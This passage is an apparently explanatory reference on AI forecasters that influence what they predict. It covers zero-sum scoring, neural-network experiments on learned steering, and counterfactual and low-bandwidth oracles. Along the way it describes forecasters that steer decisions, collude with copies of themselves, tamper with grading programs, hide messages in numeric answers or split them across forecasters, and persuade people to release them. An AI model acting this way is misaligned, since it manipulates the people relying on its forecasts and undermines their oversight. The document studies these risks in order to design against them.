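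The theorem requires the decision rule to meet three conditions. Improving the forecasts for some of the possible actions must not rule out all of them, making one action look worse must not rule out another, and changing the forecast for an action that remains ruled out must not affect the rest. The company's rule meets all three.

Unlike the earlier method, this one lets the forecasts themselves exclude disastrous policies that the principal didn't know to leave off the list. She also doesn't have to divide scores by the probability of each action. If the company sometimes launches the favourite even when the draw picks product 2, honesty is still the best strategy as long as the company occasionally launches product 2. But the incentive to be honest is weak when such launches are rare. A forecaster whose forecast for product 2 is off by ten percentage points loses 0.01 if the company launches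 it, but only 0.0001 on average if that happens 1% of the time.

### What happens without conditional forecasts

Zero-sum scoring could also be applied directly to unconditional forecasts, such as the charity website's. The following check is this reference's own calculation. Suppose two forecasters both report a self-consistent value p*, so the event has probability p*. One of them then changes its report by d, and this alone changes the event's probability by βd. Under zero-sum Brier scoring, its expected payment is its rival's error minus its own:

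(βd)² − (d − βd)² = (2β − 1)d².

This is positive only if β is above one half. A forecaster therefore gains by deviating only if it alone moves the true probability by more than half the change in its report, so that this probability ends up closer to its forecast than to its rival's.

Scoring two forecasters against each other is a clear improvement for the charity appeal. The self-consistent forecast was 70% and the strength of influence was 0.25. If the website publishes the average of two forecasts, each forecaster has half that influence, so β is 0.125. Raising one report from 70% to 80% then lowers that forecaster's expected score by 0.0075. Under the ordinary Brier rule, two equal traders in the same position exaggerated until the published forecast was 74%.

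In the bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the newspaper publishes the average of three forecasts, no forecaster alone can move the probability of a run by more than about 0.42 times the change in its own report. All three values are therefore equilibria. Every forecaster expects a score of zero in each of them, so competition removes the reason to prefer 90% but gives no reason to avoid it.

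With only two forecasters, each has more influence on the average, and some of these equilibria no longer hold. If both report 90%, one of them can switch to 0%, which lowers the average to 45% and the probability of a run to about 41%. That is closer to 0% than to 90%, so the forecaster who switches gains about 0.06. At 60%, even small deviations improve a forecaster's score, so 10% is the only equilibrium left. This is good for the depositors, but only because the middle value is 60%. In a mirror-image example with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 40% and 90%, only 90% would remain an equilibrium.

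*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* reaches a similar conclusion from a different setup. One forecaster, chosen in advance, makes its forecast public. The others see it before making their own forecasts, which stay hidden until the outcome is known. They can then predict the result exactly, so the first forecaster scores worse than they do by the size of its error, and it does best with any self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after it is published. The post proves that, if such a forecast exists, all the forecasters report the same one in equilibrium and are indifferent to which one it is. It also shows that choosing the public forecaster at random can eliminate some of these equilibria. It calls unconditional competition "very much a second-best solution", since an honest forecast can still be disastrous for the principal.

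Hudson's main mechanism therefore uses conditional forecasts, which let the newspaper's editor choose the number to print. Competition then gives the forecasters a reason to be accurate about the number she picks, and no reason to steer her towards 90%.

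## Neural networks trained against each other, and the limits of the method

Hudson's theorems describe forecasters who have reached an equilibrium. They don't show that training would produce such forecasters, so Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. The test environment has eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers that describe the circumstances of each decision. A separate network with random weights computes the true probabilities of the outcomes from the circumstances and an action.

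A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences calculates the expected utility of each of the eight actions from the forecasts. If two forecasts for an action differ, the principal uses the more favourable one. The principal then chooses an action by a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance but makes those with higher expected utility more likely.

The forecasting networks learn by gradient descent on the logarithmic score. Hudson let the gradient flow through each forecast's effect on the principal's choice, so that training would reward steering. The softmax rule makes this possible. If the principal always took the best-looking action, a tiny change in a forecast would almost never change her choice, and the gradient would not reflect the forecaster's influence.

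### How training produces steering

We can calculate the effect of such training in the earlier two-product example, where the true chances of success are 50% and 25%. Suppose the company launches each product with probability proportional to e^(10p), where p is the forecast for that product. With honest forecasts, it launches the first product 92% of the time, and 48% of its launches succeed.

When a single forecaster is trained on the Brier loss, and the gradient includes the forecaster's influence on the company's choice, training lowers the forecast for product 1 and raises the forecast for product 2, because product 2 is easier to predict. Training stops only when the forecasts reach 0% for product 1 and about 31% for product 2. By then the company launches product 2 in 96% of cases, and only 26% of its launches succeed. The forecaster's expected loss has fallen from 0.245 to 0.204.

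The distortion reinforces itself. As the forecast for product 1 gets worse, the forecaster loses more whenever the company launches that product, so it has more to gain from preventing the launch. The company also launches product 1 less often, which leaves fewer chances to correct the forecast. Hudson explains the result of the first experiment in much the same way.

### The first experiment

Networks trained without any remedy became the most accurate at forecasting the action the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped rising when the two measures diverged.

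Hudson compared these networks with two versions of zero-sum training. In the "exact" version, a network competes against a frozen copy of itself that makes identical forecasts. The other version gets two slightly different forecasts from the same network by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Each forecast competes against the other, which the training algorithm treats as fixed. Hudson applied dropout to the other networks too, so that dropout alone could not explain any difference.

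The two versions gave very similar results. Accuracy improved for the chosen action and across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising after it had levelled off for the networks with ordinary training. The zero-sum networks were slightly more accurate about chosen actions than about the rest. Hudson's explanation is that the principal's preferred actions tended to have more predictable outcomes. The differences between zero-sum and ordinary training were statistically significant, but the paper presents them as graphs and its main text doesn't give their size.

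In the exact version, a network and its copy always get the same score, so a small change in the principal's choice doesn't affect the network's reward. The remaining update is the same one a developer would get by using a stop-gradient to block the gradient through the principal's choice.

### Removing steering that a network has already learned

The second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. Hudson trained some of them with each zero-sum version and others with the gradient through the principal's choice removed. The exact version performed like removing the gradient, as expected from the argument above. The dropout version reduced steering faster, ended with more accurate forecasts and gave the principal higher utility.

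Hudson speculates in the preprint that this happened because the principal tried a wider range of actions during training. In the published version, Hudson speculates instead that small disagreements gave the more accurate forecaster a reason to get an action chosen. Both effects appear in the two-product example.

Suppose the forecaster has learned to report 0% for product 1 and 31% for product 2. The company launches product 1 only about 4% of the time, so a blocked gradient rarely corrects the false forecast. If dropout makes one copy report 10% for product 1 while the other still reports 0%, the company acts on the 10% and launches product 1 about 11% of the time. The copy that reported 10% also has the smaller error on product 1, so it gains if the company launches that product more often. This doubles the pressure on that copy to raise its forecast towards the true 50%. The other copy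 would gain if the company launched product 2 instead, but to bring that about it would have to exaggerate product 2's chances, and the company would test that exaggeration almost nine times in ten.

Hudson claims in the introduction that zero-sum training removes steering faster and more fully than removing the incentive does. The results support this only for the dropout version, which was significantly better than the blocked gradient but not significantly better than the exact version.

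### From toy networks to large models

Hudson repeated the experiments with several changes:

- the principal averaged the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one;
- she chose only among actions with above-median expected utility;
- the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score;
- more than two forecasters competed;
- the networks first trained on historical data.

None of these made a major difference. The restriction to above-median actions is the most informative check. Every action in the main experiments had some chance of being taken, so those experiments don't directly test Hudson's central claim that a principal can get honest advice while always taking the best action.

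Hudson's experiments show that scoring a network against a copy removes the pressure to steer outcomes when that pressure comes through the built-in gradient. This limits what they can show about large models, because a developer who can find that gradient path can also block it. Competition would be more useful where there is no separate path to block, such as in reinforcement learning on live questions, where the reward already includes the forecast's influence. The experiments did not cover that case.

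The experiments also didn't cover a system that plans. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a forecaster that deliberately pursues accuracy to be both the most likely source of steering and the most dangerous. The small networks learned to steer because training pushed their outputs in that direction, so their behavior is weak evidence about a system that works out for itself how to get a good score. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real data. Boeken and colleagues later cited Hudson's work on conditional forecasts, but their remedies don't use competition.

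### Forecasters who know different things

The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose product 1 has a 50% chance of success and product 2 has a 45% chance. Forecaster A knows both figures, but forecaster B believes that product 2's chance is 20%. If A is honest, the company launches product 1 and A's expected payment is zero. If A reports 51% for product 2, the company launches product 2 instead. A's forecast is off by 6 percentage points and B's by 25, so A expects to gain 0.059 under the Brier rule.

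A gains only if its exaggeration is smaller than B's mistake. So if B is right about the best product, this kind of steering lowers the company's chance of success by less than B's mistake. That gives some support to Hudson's hope that similarly capable systems will end up with similar beliefs, leaving little to gain from guessing where a rival is wrong. Hudson doesn't expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful systems and regards it as a stopgap.

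Private information can also distort forecasts when no forecaster wants to change the decision. Suppose product 1 has a 50% chance of success, while product 2 has a chance of either 60% or zero. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely, so A's honest forecast for product 2 is 30%. If B is honest, the company launches product 2 only when its chance is 60%, and A's forecast for it is scored only then. A therefore does best to report just under 50%, the closest it can get to 60% without causing a launch by itself.

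Hudson spent a long time looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would solve this problem, and now doubts that any exist. A forecaster has to consider what the principal's choice would reveal about its rivals' reports, so its best report for an action may differ from its belief about that action. Hudson conjectures that the forecasters' beliefs would converge if the principal asked them repeatedly and let them see each other's answers. But a forecaster might mislead its rivals in early rounds and profit from their errors later.

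The dropout experiment offers only limited reassurance here. Training made its forecasters more honest even though they disagreed, but their disagreements came from random changes to one network, so neither had a lasting advantage over the other.

### The comparison with decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to forecast the results of possible decisions. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular action leads to a particular outcome. The organisation making the decision takes the action that looks best based on the market prices, and the market cancels all trades that depended on other actions.

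Caspar Oesterheld sees Hudson's mechanism as essentially this design with two changes. It has no subsidy, so traders can't earn more by steering the organisation towards an action that the market initially mispriced. It also uses the most favourable forecast instead of a market price that combines everyone's views. Without the second change, a wealthy trader could hold down the price of the best action at no cost, because the market would cancel the trades.

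Hudson suggests pairing off traders so that each pair competes under zero-sum scoring, and asks why anyone would then run a market instead of questioning two experts. The usual reason is that a market combines information from people who know different things, but zero-sum scoring loses its guarantee when traders have different information.

A similar problem came up in a discussion of logical inductors, theoretical systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements through a market of simulated traders. One participant noted that these traders already compete for a fixed pool of money. But a trader with exclusive knowledge can still profit by steering decisions towards easily predicted results. The proposed remedy was to give every trader a twin with the same knowledge and make each pair's earnings sum to zero. Hudson thinks this would need only minor changes to the theory. The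 remedy would not help if a trader cared about the decision for other reasons, and it would leave the probabilities for untaken actions largely dependent on how the market happened to develop.

### Two copies of one model

The easiest way to create two equally informed AI forecasters is to copy one model. Developers could also alter each copy's input slightly at random. For example, if a system predicts which films a person will like from 1,000 of that person's ratings, the developers could change a different ten ratings for each copy. The copies would disagree a little, but neither could expect to be better informed. But a small change might greatly alter a copy's forecast or the principal's choice, and a forecaster that expected this might adjust its report. Copies also share the same blind spots, so if both wrongly believe that product 1 has a 20% chance, neither has any reason to correct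 the other.

Collusion might also be easy for copies. Their payments add up to zero, so they can't both earn a positive payment, but two copies that tell the same lie each score zero, just as they would if both were honest. As in Hudson's proof, they are supposed to stay honest because either could gain by telling the truth while the other lies.

This works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. A copy might instead reason that the other will make the same report it does. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it reported, and would have no incentive from the scoring rule to be honest. Hudson argues that the copies should follow causal decision theory, under which each considers only what its own report causes, but acknowledges that how to ensure this is an open problem.

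Training discourages collusion because it updates each copy while holding the other's forecast fixed, and so rewards a copy for breaking an agreement to lie. To keep colluding, the copies would have to avoid or withstand those updates. The protection is weaker after deployment if the developers stop training, since a copy that broke the agreement would no longer be reinforced for doing so.

### Models trained mostly on past data

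Zero-sum scoring adds nothing when a language model learns from past text, because its forecasts could not have influenced that text. The rival's score is then a constant, so the updates are the same as under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

Hudson accepts that such training can't easily teach a model how to behave once its forecasts matter. Partly for this reason, the second experiment tested whether developers could remove steering afterwards in a controlled setting. Hudson thinks this might work for a model that cares only about its current forecast. A model with longer-term goals would be a risk whether or not it steered.

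Developers could also mix decision problems into the original training. Human decisions would probably cost too much, but simple AI systems could play the principal, and older models could write many of the scenarios. However, a model trained this way might learn to be honest only in problems that resemble these exercises. Hudson considers this a somewhat unnatural way for a model to generalise, though the toy experiments can't show whether a large model would do so.

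### Principals who don't follow the rule

Believing the more favourable forecast is hardest when the other forecast is of a disaster. Suppose A says a new policy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and B says it has none. Most governments would drop the policy. But if A expects this, it can block any policy by falsely warning of a catastrophe, and nobody will be able to test the warning because the policy won't be tried.

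In equilibrium, the forecasts for the action taken agree, so a principal would never face this choice. However, the forecasters reach that equilibrium only if they expect her to follow the rule when they disagree. Hudson's alternative, averaging the forecasts, would still give a 5% chance of catastrophe here, which may be enough to stop the policy. A government could let software make the choice, but it could not then intervene if the warning were true.

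The principal must also understand the forecasts well enough to compare them. Hudson notes that people struggle with distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes with fewer. Two other AI systems could take turns grouping the outcomes by shared features, until splitting the groups further would not change the principal's mind. Hudson would keep these systems separate from the forecasters so that the goal of explaining forecasts doesn't interfere with making them accurate.

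### Forecasters that can do more than forecast

Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making events more predictable, but a forecaster can still gain by making a rival's forecast wrong. A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* gave the example of a forecaster who bribes the leading candidate in an election to drop out and then predicts that someone else will win.

Competition can make it more tempting for a forecaster to manipulate the outcome. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and two forecasters would both honestly report 90%. Under the ordinary Brier rule, a forecaster who secretly makes the candidate withdraw and reports 0% reduces its expected loss from 0.09 to zero. Under zero-sum scoring, the same manipulation raises its expected payment from zero to 0.81, because its rival still reports 90%.

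Hudson replies that, by default, a predictive model can act only by making predictions. This is a good reason to prefer such models for the job, but it no longer applies once developers let a forecaster send messages, trade or run programs.

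## Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

The remedies so far let people act on a forecast and then try to score it fairly. A principal could instead score only forecasts that nobody reads. An unread forecast can't influence the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty. But an unread forecast also can't help anyone, so the principal would hide only a few forecasts, picked at random, and read the rest.

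Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a forecaster that works this way a counterfactual oracle. Each question goes through the same steps:

1. The forecaster gives its answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with a small probability ε.
3. After an erasure, nobody sees the answer. A simple program stores it, waits for the outcome and gives the forecaster a proper score.
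4. Without an erasure, the forecaster gets a score of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned about a worse danger than a biased probability, which is that the forecaster could persuade people to release it. They assume that the forecaster is extremely intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out. Under ordinary scoring, it would give that answer. Under this scheme, an erased answer can't persuade anyone because nobody reads it, and in all other cases the forecaster has already received a score of zero before anyone reads the answer.

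### Why the reader's reaction drops out

Let q₀ be the probability of the event after an erasure. The forecaster's expected score for a report of p is

ε × S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε × S(p, q₀).

Nobody reads an erased answer, so q₀ is the same whatever the forecaster reports. A strictly proper rule therefore makes p = q₀ the only best report. The erasure rate changes the expected score but not which report is best.

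The slope of the expected score is now εg′(p)(q₀ − p). The term f′(p)g(p), which rewarded influence, is gone, so the ordinary Brier rule is enough, as it was with a stop-gradient.

Giving published forecasts a score of zero in the last step is essential. If the principal scored them too, the expected score would be εS(p, q₀) + (1 − ε)S(p, f(p)), and with a small ε, the forecaster would behave almost exactly as before.

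*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result in a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the forecaster's answer in one copy, but the score depends only on the other, where nobody reads it. The forecaster therefore has no incentive to influence the world in which people read its answer.

### What the forecast means once people read it

In the bank-run example, suppose the probability of a run is 30% if the newspaper publishes nothing. A counterfactual oracle reports 30% and has no incentive to report 90% or 100% instead. When the newspaper prints 30%, the probability of a run falls to about 25%, so the forecast is about five points too high. With this response function, the error can never exceed about eight points.

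It can be much larger elsewhere. In the earlier election, printing 0.9 lowered the favourite's chance from 0.9 to 0.64.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment. A neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, if it correctly predicts that a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been self-consistent.

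Sometimes the principal wants to know what would happen without the forecast. In the Covid-19 example, suppose policymakers would do nothing unless someone warned them. The counterfactual oracle reports that a wave is certain, the policymakers impose social distancing, and no wave comes. The forecast turns out false, but it gave them the warning they needed. No self-consistent forecast existed in that example, but there is always exactly one probability of a wave after an erasure.

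A counterfactual oracle can also save people work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle Contest* reports that the best questions asked the oracle to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced. For example, a research team could commit to spending a year on a problem if the device erases the answer. The oracle then has to predict the report the team would write. After most questions, the device doesn't erase the answer, so the team can use the predicted report without doing the year's work.

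Heitzig's objection still applies for a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive, because anyone who reads the answer knows that its premise is false. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a range instead. Under mild assumptions, the range runs from the probability without information to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. For the bank, that would be 10% to 30%, if depositors react to a range as they would to some number inside it. A fixed rule determines the range, so the forecaster can't choose between self-consistent answers. But Heitzig notes that it is hard to elicit ranges with proper scoring rules, and a depositor may not know what to do with one.

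Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, defends the original question of what would have happened without the forecast. He argues that this kind of forecast is easy to interpret, while a self-consistent forecast could be almost anything unless we understand the world very well. He also suggests asking the system for both forecasts, since a large gap between them would show the principal that the answer could be manipulative.

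Armstrong uses the example of a perverse donor to show how bad a self-consistent forecast can be. The donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000, but asks the recipient to predict the donation and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on what the donor originally intended to give, and a wider range of possible payments would make both more extreme.

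The example depends on a donor whose gift changes by a pound for every pound of change in the prediction. If the donor instead gives the average of the prediction and the original £1,000,000, minus £1, the self-consistent prediction is £999,998. Even if the prediction had 999 times as much weight as the original amount, the self-consistent prediction would be £999,000. Armstrong accepts that real donors are rarely so sensitive to predictions. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If an AI system predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may close it, making the prediction true. If it predicts an enormous profit, the owner may cancel every safe project to pay for one gamble.

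### The cost of erasing forecasts

At an erasure rate of 1%, a hundred questions yield one scored answer on average, with a 37% chance of yielding none. The last column of the table shows how many questions the principal needs to tell an accurate forecast of 30% from a false one of 40%, meaning that the difference in average loss is likely to be twice its standard error.

| Erasure rate | Questions per scored answer | Chance of no scored answer in 100 questions | Questions needed to tell 30% from 40% |
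|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 3,400 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 34,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 340,000 |

A principal who pays a human forecaster could multiply the rare scores by a hundred to keep the incentive strong, but an AI system needs enough scored examples to learn from. She also loses the use of each erased forecast, including any that would have warned of an epidemic. Still, this is less of a burden than the earlier method, which required her to occasionally choose a bad action at random.

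The zeros can cause trouble in training. If the reward is the negative of the Brier loss, zero is a perfect score, so an algorithm that learned from every question would treat 99 in 100 answers as perfect. A participant in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggests skipping the training step whenever people read the answer. The discussion also covers training the system on past data first, then using erased answers to keep it up to date.

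Erased answers are more useful for training than an equal amount of past data. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains why, citing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the system can't predict which questions the device will select, it can't behave differently on those questions. In the election example, the favourite wins with probability 0.9 after an erasure, so training on erased answers would raise the forecasts of the two systems that reported 0.78 and 0.70 to 0.90.

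The erased questions also serve as the control group that the police captain lacked, because the principal can compare their outcomes with those of similar questions whose forecasts people read. The erased questions could even provide the unbiased estimates that Chan's audits needed.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the system's planning model. People can then read every answer, but because no answers are actually erased, there are no cases for testing whether the model is right about a world without the forecast.

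### How influence can return

If the newspaper normally prints a forecast every week but leaves a blank space when the forecast is erased, depositors may suspect that it is hiding something. The oracle would then report the probability of a run after a blank space, which could be much higher than in an ordinary week. The newspaper could avoid this by not announcing which banks it asks about.

A more likely problem is that, after an erasure, the newspaper would put the same question to a second copy of the oracle and print its answer. If the second answer is also erased, nobody reads a forecast, so the second copy reports 30%. If only the first answer is erased, the newspaper prints that 30%, which would make the probability of a run about 25%, so the first copy reports 25%. With a third copy in reserve, the first would report about 20%, and with many more it would approach 10%, which is self-consistent.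 Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule, since they will want answers to all their questions and may rephrase an erased one.

Answers to related questions can reveal the same information. Depositors could infer much of an erased forecast of a run from a published forecast of the bank's share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the principal to ask several questions within one erasure and add up the scores, so she could group related questions and erase all the answers together.

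This doesn't help with forecasters that belong to someone else. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each use a counterfactual oracle to predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that people will read the other's forecast but not its own. If two newspapers did this in the bank-run example, each would have to predict the effect of the other's forecast, and they could agree only on 10%, 60% or 90%. A commenter on the post about random selection points out that the owners could avoid the problem by using the same random numbers, so that all their forecasts are withheld together. Competing companies may not want to coordinate so closely.

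Some questions have no outcome to score. If a hospital asks whether a new treatment will work, Armstrong and O'Rourke's method requires the hospital to test the treatment even when the forecast has been erased and can't guide the decision. The method is therefore of little use for policies that nobody would dare to try, or for events a century away. Rubi and Johannes also consider asking about a world in which no AI forecaster could exist, which would remove the influence of other oracles. But nobody can observe that world, so they don't know how to train a system to predict it.

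The last objections concern what the trained system pursues. One commenter notes that a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the grading program, since it runs on a physical machine. Others reply that a program that only compares two stored numbers gives the system little opportunity to tamper, and that gradient descent would not favour tampering. But a system that aims for an accurate answer and one that aims for a high recorded score behave identically until the second finds a way to cheat, so training can't distinguish between them.

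A system might also care about later questions. Shutting it down after each answer doesn't prevent this, because it could want its successors to score well and try to escape for their sake. Participants in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* reply that developers should build a system that cares only about its current score. That aim is reasonable, but the erasure procedure doesn't achieve it, and the other remedies face the same unsolved problem.

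### Forecasting from past data

Christiano asked Armstrong whether erasure was necessary. His alternative, which Armstrong named a backward-facing oracle, searches for the pattern that best fits past data and applies it to the new question, without taking into account the effects of its answer.

If people read the system's forecasts and it keeps learning from the results, it tends to settle on a self-consistent forecast, as in the retraining described earlier, but it does not reliably pick the one with the best score. Suppose a forecast of z leads to an average outcome of z². Both 0 and 1 are self-consistent, but a system that starts between them will drift to 0, even if outcomes near 1 are easier to predict.

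Armstrong found a less obvious problem when there are several stable forecasts. Suppose that, by chance, most of the early bank runs happened in the north. The system then forecasts a 90% chance of a run for northern banks and 10% for southern ones. Depositors react to these forecasts and make both accurate, so the outcomes seem to confirm a regional difference that the forecasts created. Erasing a few forecasts would expose the mistake.

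Armstrong also simulated a quantity between −5 and 5 that depends on the forecast. A system that always predicted the average of past outcomes ended at 4 in 69% of a thousand runs and got stuck at −5 in the rest. In both cases, its predictions were worse at the end than early on. A counterfactual oracle with an erasure rate of 10% soon reached the correct answer for erased questions. He designed the response function to show these differences, so the percentages don't carry over to real forecasts.

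He first thought that a backward-facing oracle was unlikely to seriously manipulate people, because it would have to stumble on exactly the right message. He later withdrew this argument because a system could also learn manipulation gradually. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bases its safety argument on a related condition, that the consequences of deploying a predictor give no direct signal for training it. A backward-facing oracle that learns from its own published forecasts does not meet this condition.

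### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the forecaster can say. The principal lists the answers she considers safe, which in the extreme case are only "yes" and "no".

The list protects against answers that carry a hidden message or a persuasive argument. Even a number can do this if it is long enough. Armstrong imagines a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits, read as positions in the alphabet, spell SUPERINT. The owner reads this as a hint and builds a superintelligent AI, which then earns exactly that profit. Armstrong's simulation represented such tricks as a tiny range of forecasts around 2.5 that gave a perfect score. A forecaster limited to whole numbers never found this range, while one that could use tenths chose 2.5 every time.

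A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the newspaper allows only 10% and 90%, the forecaster is still indifferent between them and may cause a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The question about the bank does not meet this condition, because 10% is clearly the better answer if the newspaper prints nothing, but 90% is just as good if the newspaper prints it.

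On suitable questions, the design has an advantage over erasure because the principal can score every answer. It can also handle judgements that are hard to define in advance. For example, to choose a research project, the principal could fund both the forecaster's recommendation and a project picked at random, and later reward the forecaster according to how much better its recommendation did.

The forecaster must care only about its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Using several forecasters creates the same risk. Suppose the principal considers any answer of up to five bits safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but her question has 1,024 and so needs ten bits. She could ask one forecaster for the first five bits and another for the last five, as long as she can check and score the first five before asking for the rest. If she can check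 only the combined answer, the two forecasters could together send a message that is too long for either to send alone.
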